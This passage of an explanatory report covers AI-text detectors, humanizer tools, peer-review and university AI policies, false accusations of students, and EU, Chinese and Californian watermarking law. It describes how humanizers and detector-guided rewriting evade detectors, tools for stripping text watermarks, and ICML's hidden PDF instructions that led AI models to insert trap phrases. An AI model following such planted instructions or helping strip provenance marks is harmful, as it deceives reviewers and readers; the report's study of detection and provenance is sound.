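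They also attacked their own detector, DAMAGE, by fine-tuning GPT-4o to turn AI text into text like the humanized samples it had misclassified as human. DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of the new rewriter's output at its default threshold. This is encouraging, but the attack was fairly mild because the rewriter learned from a fixed set of examples. StealthRL and MASH, described earlier, used a detector's classifications of their own attempts, and this test doesn't show that DAMAGE would withstand those methods.

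### Why a humanizer can leave its own signature

Some humanizers are ordinary chat models instructed to write in a certain way, and Masrour and colleagues extracted the instructions from several of them. Like a plain paraphraser, such a tool replaces one model's habits with another's. Masrour and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning doesn't remove all of the second model's habits. Simpler tools leave cruder traces. One splits every sentence into single clauses, and others swap in synonyms that don't fit the context.

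Rewriting can therefore increase the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and ordinary human writing. It moves the text away from typical AI prose, but not necessarily towards anything a person would write. For example, StealthRL's rewrites are implausibly unpredictable for human writing.

A humanizer's signature is evidence that the tool was used, not of who wrote the original. Shill and Nandi found that DIPPER left its signature on human documents too. If both human and AI texts go through the same rewriter, the total variation distance between the two groups can only fall or stay the same. A detector that relies on the tool's signature would flag a student who wrote an essay herself and then used a humanizer to polish it or to avoid a false accusation.

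### Commercial detectors on humanized text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is an independent comparison by two University of Chicago researchers of Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa detector on several kinds of writing. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram missed at most 2% of the texts from any of the four AI models tested. Pangram also held up best on text from StealthGPT, a humanizer. All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school.

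The test used only one tool, StealthGPT, so it can't show how well the detectors work against humanizers in general. In the study by Russell and colleagues, Pangram detected 90% of the humanized o1-pro articles and GPTZero detected 47%. Pangram advertises 97% for its best model in the same study. The study had only 30 humanized articles, so the difference between 90% and 97% is two articles.

Pangram also publishes its own detection rates for individual humanizers, which range from 90.3% for Undetectable AI to 100% for several others. GPTZero's Thomas, in *Detecting AI Humanized Text*, calls GPTZero the best detector for such text. Both are vendors' claims about their own products, and the independent results favour Pangram. The comparisons by Jabarian and Imas, Masrour and colleagues, and Russell and colleagues did not include Turnitin, which many universities use, so they don't show how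 well it handles humanized text.

Imitating a particular author is another way to avoid typical AI style. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors missed 1 to 5% of the imitations in fiction and 24 to 29% in scientific writing. Pangram had clearly outperformed GPTZero on humanized articles but was only slightly better here, so a detector's ranking on one kind of disguised text is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

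The 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues is much less favourable to detection. The seven commercial detectors gave the most effective humanizer's output an average probability of 0.96 of being human. If each detector counts equally in that figure, the lowest average from any one detector was at least 0.72. The least effective humanizer's output scored far lower. A detector's success rate therefore depends heavily on which humanizers the testers choose.

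How well a detector catches humanized text also depends on when it is tested. Detection companies retrain their detectors on the output of popular humanizers, and humanizer companies can change their models until the text passes again, often without announcing a new version. A test from 2025 may therefore describe a detector and a humanizer that have both since changed. Someone trying to avoid detection can check a text against current detectors before submitting it, but the submitted text stays the same, and a later detector may recognise it.

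## What happens to institutions that rely on detecting AI text?

Conferences and universities have to decide about particular reviews and essays now, so they can't wait for detectors to catch up with humanizers. Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication, is the best-documented case. Some conferences and journals forbid reviewers to use AI at all. Others let them use it to polish their own prose but not to write the review. Experiments suggest that detectors are more useful for enforcing a complete ban than a rule that allows polishing. Under either rule, though, they mostly catch careless people.

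### A rule that allows polishing

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote for conferences between 2013 and 2017, before LLM chatbots existed. They had language models produce new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human help. Some models received only the paper and the conference's guidelines, and others also received general advice on good reviewing. Some expanded a list of key points from the human review into a text about four times as long. For the polished reviews, the model received only the human review and had to improve its wording without changing the content, which is the only kind of help a polishing rule permits.

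The table shows the share of reviews that three detectors classified as AI-written, in a test set that used several newer models. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a review "mixed", which the table doesn't count as AI-written.

| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, from the paper and guidelines | 97% | 96% | 72% |
| AI, with general reviewing advice | 99% | 96% | 68% |
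| AI, expanding a person's key points | 93% | 89% | 63% |
| Human, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Human, without AI | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The commercial detectors find nearly all the AI reviews, but they would also wrongly flag about 3% of the reviewers who used AI only to polish their text, as the rule allows. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That assumes every reviewer polished with AI. If only a third did, there would be about 750, which is still far too many to base misconduct charges on the detectors' results.

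For reviewers who obey the rule, the risk of being misclassified also depends on which model polished their review. Pangram misclassified 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. GPTZero misclassified 1.3% and 9.2%, respectively.

Two of the five detectors that Saha and colleagues tested, Binoculars and a simple one based on average word probability, flagged at most 0.1% of the polished reviews in this test set, though the researchers say in their summary that all five misclassify a notable share. But these two caught only 22% and 46% of the reviews that AI wrote from the paper and guidelines, so they are of little use for enforcing the rule.

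The researchers also ran 2,000 reviews through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. The reviews came from two older models, whose text the detectors had recognised more easily. The table again counts only verdicts of "AI".

| Detector | AI reviews, before | AI reviews, after | Polished human reviews, before | Polished human reviews, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100% | 45% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
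| GPTZero | 97% | 87% | 3.0% | 66% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPTZero's detection of AI reviews held up best against the humanizer, but its errors on polished human reviews rose more than twentyfold after they were humanized. It may have been detecting patterns that the humanizer itself left in the text. A reviewer who followed the rule and then humanized her text to avoid a false accusation would have been far more likely to face one.

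Saha and colleagues tried to improve detection with information specific to peer review. When they compared each review with AI-written reviews of the same paper, they still misclassified at least 4% of polished reviews. A classifier trained on peer reviews lowered that error to 1.4%, but only when its training data included text from the same models. For a model missing from the training data, the error rate was as high as 11.5%, and conferences can't know in advance which models reviewers will use. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a polishing rule reliably.

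### Why a complete ban is easier to check

A rule that lets reviewers use AI only to polish their prose depends on who supplied the judgments in a review, and the final text may not show that. One reviewer might write down "new method, weak comparisons, unclear proof" and have a model expand the notes, which breaks the rule. Another might write a full review and have a model smooth the prose, which the rule allows. The two reviews can look much the same, and the conference never sees the drafts that would distinguish them.

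Under a complete ban, both reviewers have broken the rule, so the detector only has to distinguish unassisted human writing from everything else, which current detectors do much better. A conference can also act on "mixed" verdicts, which it has to ignore under a polishing rule. After humanization, Pangram classified 45% of the AI reviews as "AI" and another 48% as "mixed", so it would catch about 93% of them under a ban and 45% under a polishing rule.

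A ban also changes the consequences of an error. When a detector mistakes a polished review for a human one, a violation is missed, but nobody who followed the rule is accused. Such misses would be common with Pangram, which classified 75% of the polished reviews as human, and less common with GPTZero, which classified 11% as human. The ban is easier to enforce against reviews written by AI than against light editing.

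Pangram's perfect record on unassisted reviews may overstate its accuracy. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may have been trained on these reviews, which had been public for years. The reviewers were also writing in 2017, before they could have picked up vocabulary from chatbot prose, as people today may have.

### What happened under both rules

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used both rules at once. Some reviewers agreed to a complete ban. The others could use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers enforced the ban with hidden instructions in each paper's PDF instead of detectors. The instructions told any AI model that read the PDF to include two particular phrases in the review.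 The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and checked every match by hand. They estimated the chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

This trap caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the reviews. The conference removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues say the method is easy to circumvent and may catch only the most careless reviewers, such as someone who gives the PDF to a chatbot and pastes in its answer.

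An anonymous survey found many more violations than the trap did. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. The survey excluded reviewers the trap had caught. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, the trap missed more than four in five of those who broke the ban. Many may have used AI only for tasks the trap couldn't detect, such as polishing their writing.

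Violations were more common under the permissive rule, where 36.5% of respondents reported at least one forbidden use of AI. For example, 24% had used it to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16% to draft an outline or part of the review. In addition, 41% had used it to check a paper's technical correctness, which the rule neither clearly allowed nor forbade. Some reviewers said they had been unsure where the limit was. A rule that allows AI use only up to a point can therefore be hard to apply, even for someone who knows exactly how the review was written.

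Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classified only about half of those written under the ban as human. That result is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 22.5% of respondents admitted using AI. Some respondents may have concealed their AI use. Conscientious reviewers may also have been more likely to respond, since holders of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented. Pangram may also make more errors on current human writing than on reviews from 2017.

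The ban changed behaviour, even though most violators escaped. The organisers randomly assigned one of the two rules to reviewers who were willing to work under either. Of the sampled reviews, Pangram classified 48% of those written under the ban as human, compared with 35% of those written under the permissive rule. But the choice of rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates. In a separate random comparison, the conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rule.

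### A polishing rule for whole papers

NeurIPS did enforce a polishing rule in 2026, for authors rather than reviewers. Its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, required authors to write the text largely themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or other minor changes. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence of how another 123 were written, such as earlier versions.

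The organisers had Pangram score each paper in passages of about 100 words. They rejected 77 papers because it flagged at least 90% of the passages. They applied a threshold of 80% to another 79 because they had other grounds for suspicion, such as several papers by the same sole author. The remaining 22 had at least half their passages flagged, and their authors had either denied using AI or not declared it.

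One wrongly flagged passage matters less in a long paper, because the detector can check many others. Suppose a polished paper has 20 passages and Pangram has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags ten or more is below one in a billion. But Saha and colleagues warn that the errors may not be independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper. A writer whose polished prose resembles a chatbot's could have most passages flagged for the same reason.

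The organisers' checks only partly rule this out. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, had even half its text flagged, so heavy flagging of unassisted papers seems unlikely. Pangram also flagged none of the passages with edits that the rule might permit, but the organisers tried each kind of edit on only ten passages. A detector that wrongly flags one passage in ten would flag none of the ten about a third of the time.

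The NeurIPS case suggests that an institution can act on a polishing rule in extreme cases if it has a long text and other evidence. It doesn't show how many rejected authors had broken the rule, and none of the organisers' tests used a humanizer.

### Why honest students use humanizers

Universities face the same problem with essays, and their students have an obvious reason to disguise AI text. Good figures on humanizer use are scarce. The closest come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), for which the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates. The Decoder reports that 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024, and that 17% had generated text and then edited it with a digital tool. That tool could be a humanizer, a grammar checker or another chatbot, so the share who used humanizers is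 probably below 17%.

Some students who write their own essays use similar tools because they fear being falsely flagged. According to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), they often pay 10 to 20 US dollars a month for apps that scan an essay before submission and let them rewrite the passages that look AI-written. They may then change good sentences because of a detector's mistake.

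Many students who use AI fear that a detector will wrongly flag their work. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed about this. In a larger survey of 10,330 students in several countries, 77% of those who used AI reported the same anxiety. Studiosity, which sells academic support to universities and so has an interest in the subject, commissioned the poll and conducted the larger survey. One student described avoiding certain words, phrases and persuasive techniques because they are now associated with AI.

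These surveys measure fear of false accusations, not how often they occur. They also asked people who use AI, some of whom may worry about being correctly flagged. Still, when students change their style to avoid suspicion, the typical signs of AI writing become less useful to everyone, because whether a text contains them depends on whether the writer knows about them as well as whether the writer used a chatbot.

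### False accusations and second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them on essays by native and non-native English speakers. According to *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026), the detectors wrongly flagged over 61% of the non-native speakers' essays but were nearly perfect on the native speakers' essays. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and fewer idioms, which makes their words more predictable, so detectors that treat predictable text as AI-written will flag them more often.

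That figure is out of date and does not describe the best current detectors, which make very few errors on unassisted text in most recent tests. Masrour and colleagues found the same for the detector they tried on student essays, many by second-language writers. But much of this evidence concerns Pangram and GPTZero, and it may not apply to Turnitin.

Second-language writers also face a newer risk of having their work flagged as AI, because they have more reason to use translation and polishing tools. Saha and colleagues used ordinary translation software to translate human-written reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. Pangram classified at least 1% of the results as fully AI-written in every combination they tried, and 4.5% in one. Grammar checking seems safer. When the researchers accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human-written reviews, Pangram classified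 89 as human, 11 as mixed and none as AI.

Even a modest error rate can do serious harm if a university handles the accusation badly. In July 2025 the official ombudsman for students in England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI misconduct. Three involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman upheld or partly upheld three of the four complaints. Aformeziem describes a second-language speaker who told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel took this as an admission of AI paraphrasing, and the university never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for such students.

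In another case, the university didn't show an international student the evidence before the hearing. A third student, who has autism, received a penalty before the university reconsidered and cleared them. The same software had wrongly flagged this student's work once before, which shows that errors can affect the same person repeatedly. Four published cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and a better detector wouldn't have made the hearings fair.

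Turnitin warns against using its score as the only basis for action against a student. The company told NPR (*Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, 2025) that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. Broward County, one of the largest American school districts, says it uses the tool to start conversations with students, not to grade them.

### What a flag means after rewriting

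When dishonest students rewrite AI text to avoid detection, a flag becomes weaker evidence against every student, including those who never do this. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 8,000 written by students and 2,000 by AI. Its detector has a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 80 honest students. At first it also catches 90% of the AI essays, or 1,800, so about 4% of the flagged essays are honest. After students start using humanizers, it catches only 30%, or 600, and the honest share of flagged essays rises to about 12%.

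| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 1,800 | 600 |
| Honest essays flagged | 80 | 80 |
| All flags | 1,880 | 680 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4.3% | 11.8% |

Honest students are as likely to be flagged as before, but a flagged student is now almost three times as likely to be innocent. A panel that still assumes 24 in 25 flags are correct, as they once were, would trust the detector too much.

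The 30% figure is only an illustration. In the test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram flagged 45% of the humanized texts as AI and the open detectors flagged none, while GPTZero still caught 87%. A lower false positive rate would help a lot. At 0.1%, the detector would flag only eight honest students, and about 1.3% of flags would be wrong even after rewriting.

The average false positive rate can also hide unequal risk. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 honest students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 60 of them (3%) but only 20 of the other 6,000. The overall rate is still 1%, but the second-language writers receive three-quarters of the false accusations while making up a quarter of the honest students.

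The risk of a false flag also grows as students submit more essays. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, about 18% of honest students would be flagged at least once over 20 essays. If the errors depend on personal style, fewer students would be flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly. A panel might then mistake the repeated errors for a pattern of cheating.

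### Who still gets caught

Some students who submit AI essays use humanizers. Suppose half of 2,000 such students do. The detector catches 900 of the 1,000 who submit the chatbot's text unchanged and 300 of the 1,000 who humanize it. Three-quarters of the students it catches therefore didn't use a humanizer, although both groups broke the same rule. Students who can pay for an effective humanizer, or who know that such tools exist, are a third as likely to be caught.

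Saha and colleagues expect the same problem with a complete ban on AI in peer review, where detection would mostly catch careless violators and push determined ones towards better evasion. ICLR, another machine learning conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose AI use and rejects papers that conceal extensive use. But Saha and colleagues note that conferences usually punish someone only when there is verifiable evidence, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Relying on such evidence also tends to catch careless people, because a reviewer who checks the references before submitting doesn't leave any.

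The ban at ICML reduced AI use despite uneven enforcement. Of the reviewers who avoided AI and explained why, 62% mentioned the conference's policy. Probably few of them complied only out of fear of the trap, which was easy to avoid. They also gave up a real advantage, since 76% of the reviewers who used AI said it had saved them time. One respondent to Kim and colleagues' survey argued that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others preferred a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand.

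Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. According to Aformeziem, the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses dropped Turnitin's detector in 2024, followed by the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Dropping a detector ends its false flags but makes careless copying harder to catch, unless the university changes how it assesses students. Aformeziem recommends oral examinations and work submitted in stages, but concedes that these take more staff time per student than a take-home essay.

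## What do provenance laws require, and can they work if marks can be removed?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies that serve the European market to mark what their systems generate. The Act places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that publish with them, but it has no rule against removing a mark. Whether such a law can work depends on how durable the marks have to be and what people hope to learn from them.

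### What providers must mark

Under the Act, a provider supplies an AI system under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and a deployer uses one under its own authority, as a newspaper might. Providers must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and make this output detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the accepted state of the art.

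The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these words, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a robust method still works after both common alterations and deliberate attacks, but a provider doesn't have to use a method that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which may lag behind experimental research. Feasibility doesn't depend on an individual company's resources.

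This reading matters for text because the sentence-level watermarks that best survive paraphrasing are still research prototypes, and AliMark gets its robustness by drafting every sentence 64 times. A provider could reasonably argue today that the law doesn't require anything so experimental or costly. That argument will weaken over time because the Commission expects providers to update their marks as the technology improves.

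The Act exempts AI that only assists with "standard editing" or that doesn't substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation, but summaries need a mark. The guidelines are less clear about a rewrite that changes a text's style but keeps its meaning. In one passage, editing stops being standard when a material change affects "meaning, style or intent", which would include such a rewrite. But the example of a paraphrase that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning". Under the broader wording, a company that offers a humanizer in the EU has to mark the humanizer's output.

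Under the Act's exemption for translation, a company that offers only translation doesn't have to mark its output, even if AI wrote the original text. A watermarked article can therefore lose much of its watermark in translation without anyone breaking the Act.

Computer code and output of only a few words need no mark. Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, but does not explicitly cover a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marks. A company that turns an open-weight model into a public chatbot must mark the chatbot's text, but the model's developer may have no duty to make marking easy.

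Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marks. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a humanizer business with an annual turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### When readers must be told

Deployers have a narrower duty to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or public services. This rule doesn't cover novels, most advertising or private use. The European Commission cites students writing homework with AI as an example of private use, so the Act leaves schools and universities to decide whether to require disclosure.

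Deployers don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to consider the substance and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough.

The town's press officer, who had a chatbot draft the release about the library, would probably meet this test because she checked the attendance figures and the town is responsible for its own website. But if she then used a humanizer or another AI tool to restyle the approved text, the town could lose the exemption and have to label the release, because the Commission treats text that AI reformulates after editorial sign-off as AI-generated.

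### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) turns these general duties into specific ones. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show they comply with the Act, while other companies have to prove their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

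The Code requires both signed metadata and a watermark in files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs. Plain text can't hold metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts text shorter than 200 tokens because current methods reach only "a basic level of reliability" at that length. That matches the test described earlier, in which the public version of SynthID-Text went undetected in most passages of that length.

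Measure 3.3 of the Code requires marks to survive "typical processing operations", which include synonym replacement, paraphrasing, changing a file's format, and machine-translating a text into another language and back. But signatories only have to assess how well their marks resist deliberate attacks, such as attempts to remove a mark. The Code therefore treats paraphrasing as ordinary processing, even though paraphrasing replaces the words that carry a watermark.

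No watermark now in use for chatbot text has been shown to meet that standard. Luan and colleagues tested six watermarks, and none remained reliably detectable after a chat model paraphrased the text. Rijo reports that OpenAI's own detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Signatories can still comply, because Measure 3.3 applies only "to the extent technically feasible" and sets no minimum detection rate. A regulator who suspects a company's watermark is too weak has no required detection rate to compare it with, and would have to show that a better method was available at a reasonable cost.

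The Code also lets signatories restrict access to their plain-text detectors, on the grounds that unreliable results could mislead people. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must still get free access, and signatories must lift the restriction once better methods become standard. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to people who may encounter the content. For now, someone who receives a suspicious letter may have to ask a journalist or researcher to test it.

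Bontcheva and colleagues also considered forensic detection, their term for detection without marks, which includes the detectors discussed earlier, such as Pangram. They judged it too immature to meet the Act's requirements, so a signatory may offer it as an additional way to find text that has lost its mark, but not as a substitute for marking. Logging what a system generates is also optional.

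Each company's detector currently recognises only certain marks. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. That would save a journalist from running dozens of separate tests. It wouldn't help with thoroughly rewritten text, because rewriting could easily remove the signpost along with the watermark.

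### What Measure 1.2 forbids

Measure 1.2 is headed "Non-removal of markings", but most of it concerns metadata. Signatories must try to keep existing metadata marks when users put marked content into their systems. Their terms of use must also forbid intentionally removing or tampering with "metadata markings", with exceptions for legitimate work such as security audits and research. For open-source systems, advice in the documentation is enough. None of these rules mentions watermarks.

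The measure ends with a broader promise that signatories will not offer or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" in AI content. These markings include watermarks.

| Rule for signatories | Metadata | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Try to preserve existing marks on users' input | Yes | No |
| Forbid deliberate removal in the terms of use | Yes | No |
| Don't offer or promote removal tools | Yes | Yes |

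The terms that the Code requires therefore prohibit deliberately stripping the Content Credential from a chatbot's PDF. They don't prohibit having the text reworded to defeat its watermark, although a company's own rules may prohibit that too. The company can't sell a tool for either purpose. An ordinary chatbot that can paraphrase isn't such a tool, because removing marks isn't its purpose. How the promise applies to a model's answers to individual requests is a separate question.

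Bontcheva and colleagues don't explain why the required ban covers metadata and not watermarks, but a workable ban on altering watermarks would be hard to write. Users can't see which words carry the watermark, and ordinary editing weakens it, so a strict ban would stop them from revising their own drafts. A ban on intentional removal alone would depend on a motive that the edited text doesn't reveal. The required ban therefore does little for text, because copying a paragraph out of its file removes the metadata and leaves the watermark, which the ban doesn't protect.

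### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Anthropic, one of the signatories, announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, and a provider can't know where a text will end up. The worldwide watermark puzzled Raschka at first, because the software adds it as the model writes, so a company could in principle switch it on only for European users. By December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for 19 models and warned that the watermarks may be unreliable in some uses of six older ones.

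Many users objected. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) describes a fear that the watermark would become a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI. Some subscribers cancelled, and US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*.

Developers released removal tools within days. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, said he built the first version of his in about five hours. More than 14,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have since starred it. Meyer says he supports attribution but objects that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", because it can appear whether Claude wrote a text or only helped edit it. Sabrina Ramonov, an AI educator who made another tool, wrote that watermarks "punish normal users, not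 bad actors".

Almost nobody could check whether these tools worked, because a conclusive test would need Anthropic's detector, which was still closed to the public in December. Meyer's tool isn't guaranteed to remove a watermark. It deletes hidden characters and metadata and then rewrites the text, but Claude's text watermark has no hidden characters, so only the rewriting could affect it. Earlier experiments suggest that a thorough rewrite by a model without a watermark would usually remove the watermark, while a light rewrite might leave enough of the pattern to detect in a long text.

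Dmitri Roussinov, a lecturer at the University of Strathclyde, told Business Insider that the Act may require providers of removal tools to mark their output if the tools use AI to regenerate text. A provider that complied would then replace another company's watermark with its own.

Keeping the detector private makes removal harder to perfect. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University warns that once a detector is public, people can use it to build removal tools. Luan and colleagues used a detector's output in a similar way to forge watermarks. But most readers can't use a private detector, and they are the people the Act is supposed to inform.

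### Does the law survive removal tools?

The technology law scholar Lilian Edwards thinks provenance laws can work even if marks can be removed. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026) argues that Meyer's removal tool doesn't breach the AI Act, because the marking duties apply to providers and not to outsiders who build such tools. Anthropic doesn't breach the Act merely because people can remove its watermark either, because the law requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. The Code tells providers to prepare for plausible attacks and keep their precautions up to date. People have long made tools that strip metadata and watermarks, but Edwards expects most ordinary users to ignore these tools, so the marks should remain useful in everyday commerce.

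She also answers the complaint that Anthropic marks too much text. The Act neither requires nor forbids a mark on lightly edited text. If the law allowed marks only on text written entirely by AI, a mark could no longer alert readers to the wider possibility that AI had generated or altered the text.

Contracts might restrict removal where the Act does not. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". Edwards thinks this could apply to a removal tool, but doubts that the company would sue. According to Kollnig, neither the Act nor the terms appear to ban making or sharing such tools. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits presenting a model's output as human-written, so someone who removes a watermark for that purpose could still break the rules.

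Edwards makes a convincing case that companies can comply with the law, but it is harder to show that the law protects readers. The Act's aims include reducing deception, impersonation and fraud, and people who intend to deceive have the strongest reason to remove a mark. Thibaud Gloaguen of ETH Zurich told Business Insider that people will always find a way to remove a watermark. Edwards largely agrees. She expects ordinary people to accept automatic marks and unscrupulous people to evade them, as happened with laws that required labels on spam.

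Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 watermarked texts, 900 for ordinary purposes and 100 to deceive. If the watermark remains detectable in 80% of the ordinary texts and 10% of the deceptive ones, a detector will find 720 ordinary texts and 10 deceptive ones. Only about 1.4% of the texts it finds are deceptive, compared with a third of the 270 it misses. These numbers are invented, but whenever deceivers are more likely to remove marks, deceptive texts will make up a smaller share of the AI texts that are still marked than of all AI texts.

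The law is therefore better suited to purposes where nobody is trying to remove the marks. For example, a business can check which of its documents a chatbot helped to write. Regulators can also enforce the marking duty without catching anyone who removes a mark, by generating new text with a provider's system and running the detector on it before anyone edits it.

### What other large providers do

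Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. The detector Google opened to everyone in October 2026 is for images, video and audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). It recognises marks from four companies, but a clean scan can't prove that a person made the file (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

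On 5 October, OpenAI set out its plans in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI marks text automatically only in the EU. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, this marking covers eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, while businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere. Some of those businesses will need to opt in, because a company that offers an AI product under its own name in the EU is a provider with its own duty to mark.

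An essay that an American student generates with ChatGPT may therefore have no watermark to remove, while the same request to Claude would produce marked text. An investigator who finds no watermark has to know each company's policy, and often the user's location, before drawing any conclusion.

### China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require a visible notice on text from public chatbots and similar services, and a hidden label in the metadata of files. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. They go further than Europe's law on removal, forbidding any person or organisation to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. A developer in Meyer's position would face a legal question in China that the AI Act doesn't raise.

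The word "maliciously" in the Chinese ban leaves room for ordinary editing, and users can obtain text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record. Every reader can see a visible notice without a detector, but anyone can easily delete it, and the remaining text may hold no trace of it.

California's AI Transparency Act, sometimes described as a close equivalent of Article 50, took effect on the same day but doesn't require watermarks in AI-generated text. Edwards writes that it will, but the statute, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires hidden disclosures and a free public detection tool only for image, video and audio content, or combinations of these. From 2027, the Act also restricts large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, but only data that follows established technical standards, which text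 watermarks don't yet have.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required mark for AI text | Machine-readable mark | Visible notice, plus metadata in files | None |
| Limits on removing marks | None in the Act; the Code's signatories must forbid tampering with metadata | Nobody may remove labels maliciously | Large platforms, from 2027 |
| Limits on removal tools | Only for the Code's signatories | Nobody may provide tools for malicious removal | None for individual developers |

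### What a found mark and a missing mark can prove

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence of a text's origin than failing to find one. Suppose that, before testing a text, an investigator thinks it is equally likely to come from a person or from ChatGPT with its watermark switched on. The table shows how likely ChatGPT is to be the source, given the test result. It uses the detection rates that OpenAI reports, 80% for unedited 200-token passages and 17% when a quarter of the words have been changed, with a false positive rate of 1%.

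| Text | If the detector finds a mark | If it finds no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99% | 17% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 94% | 46% |

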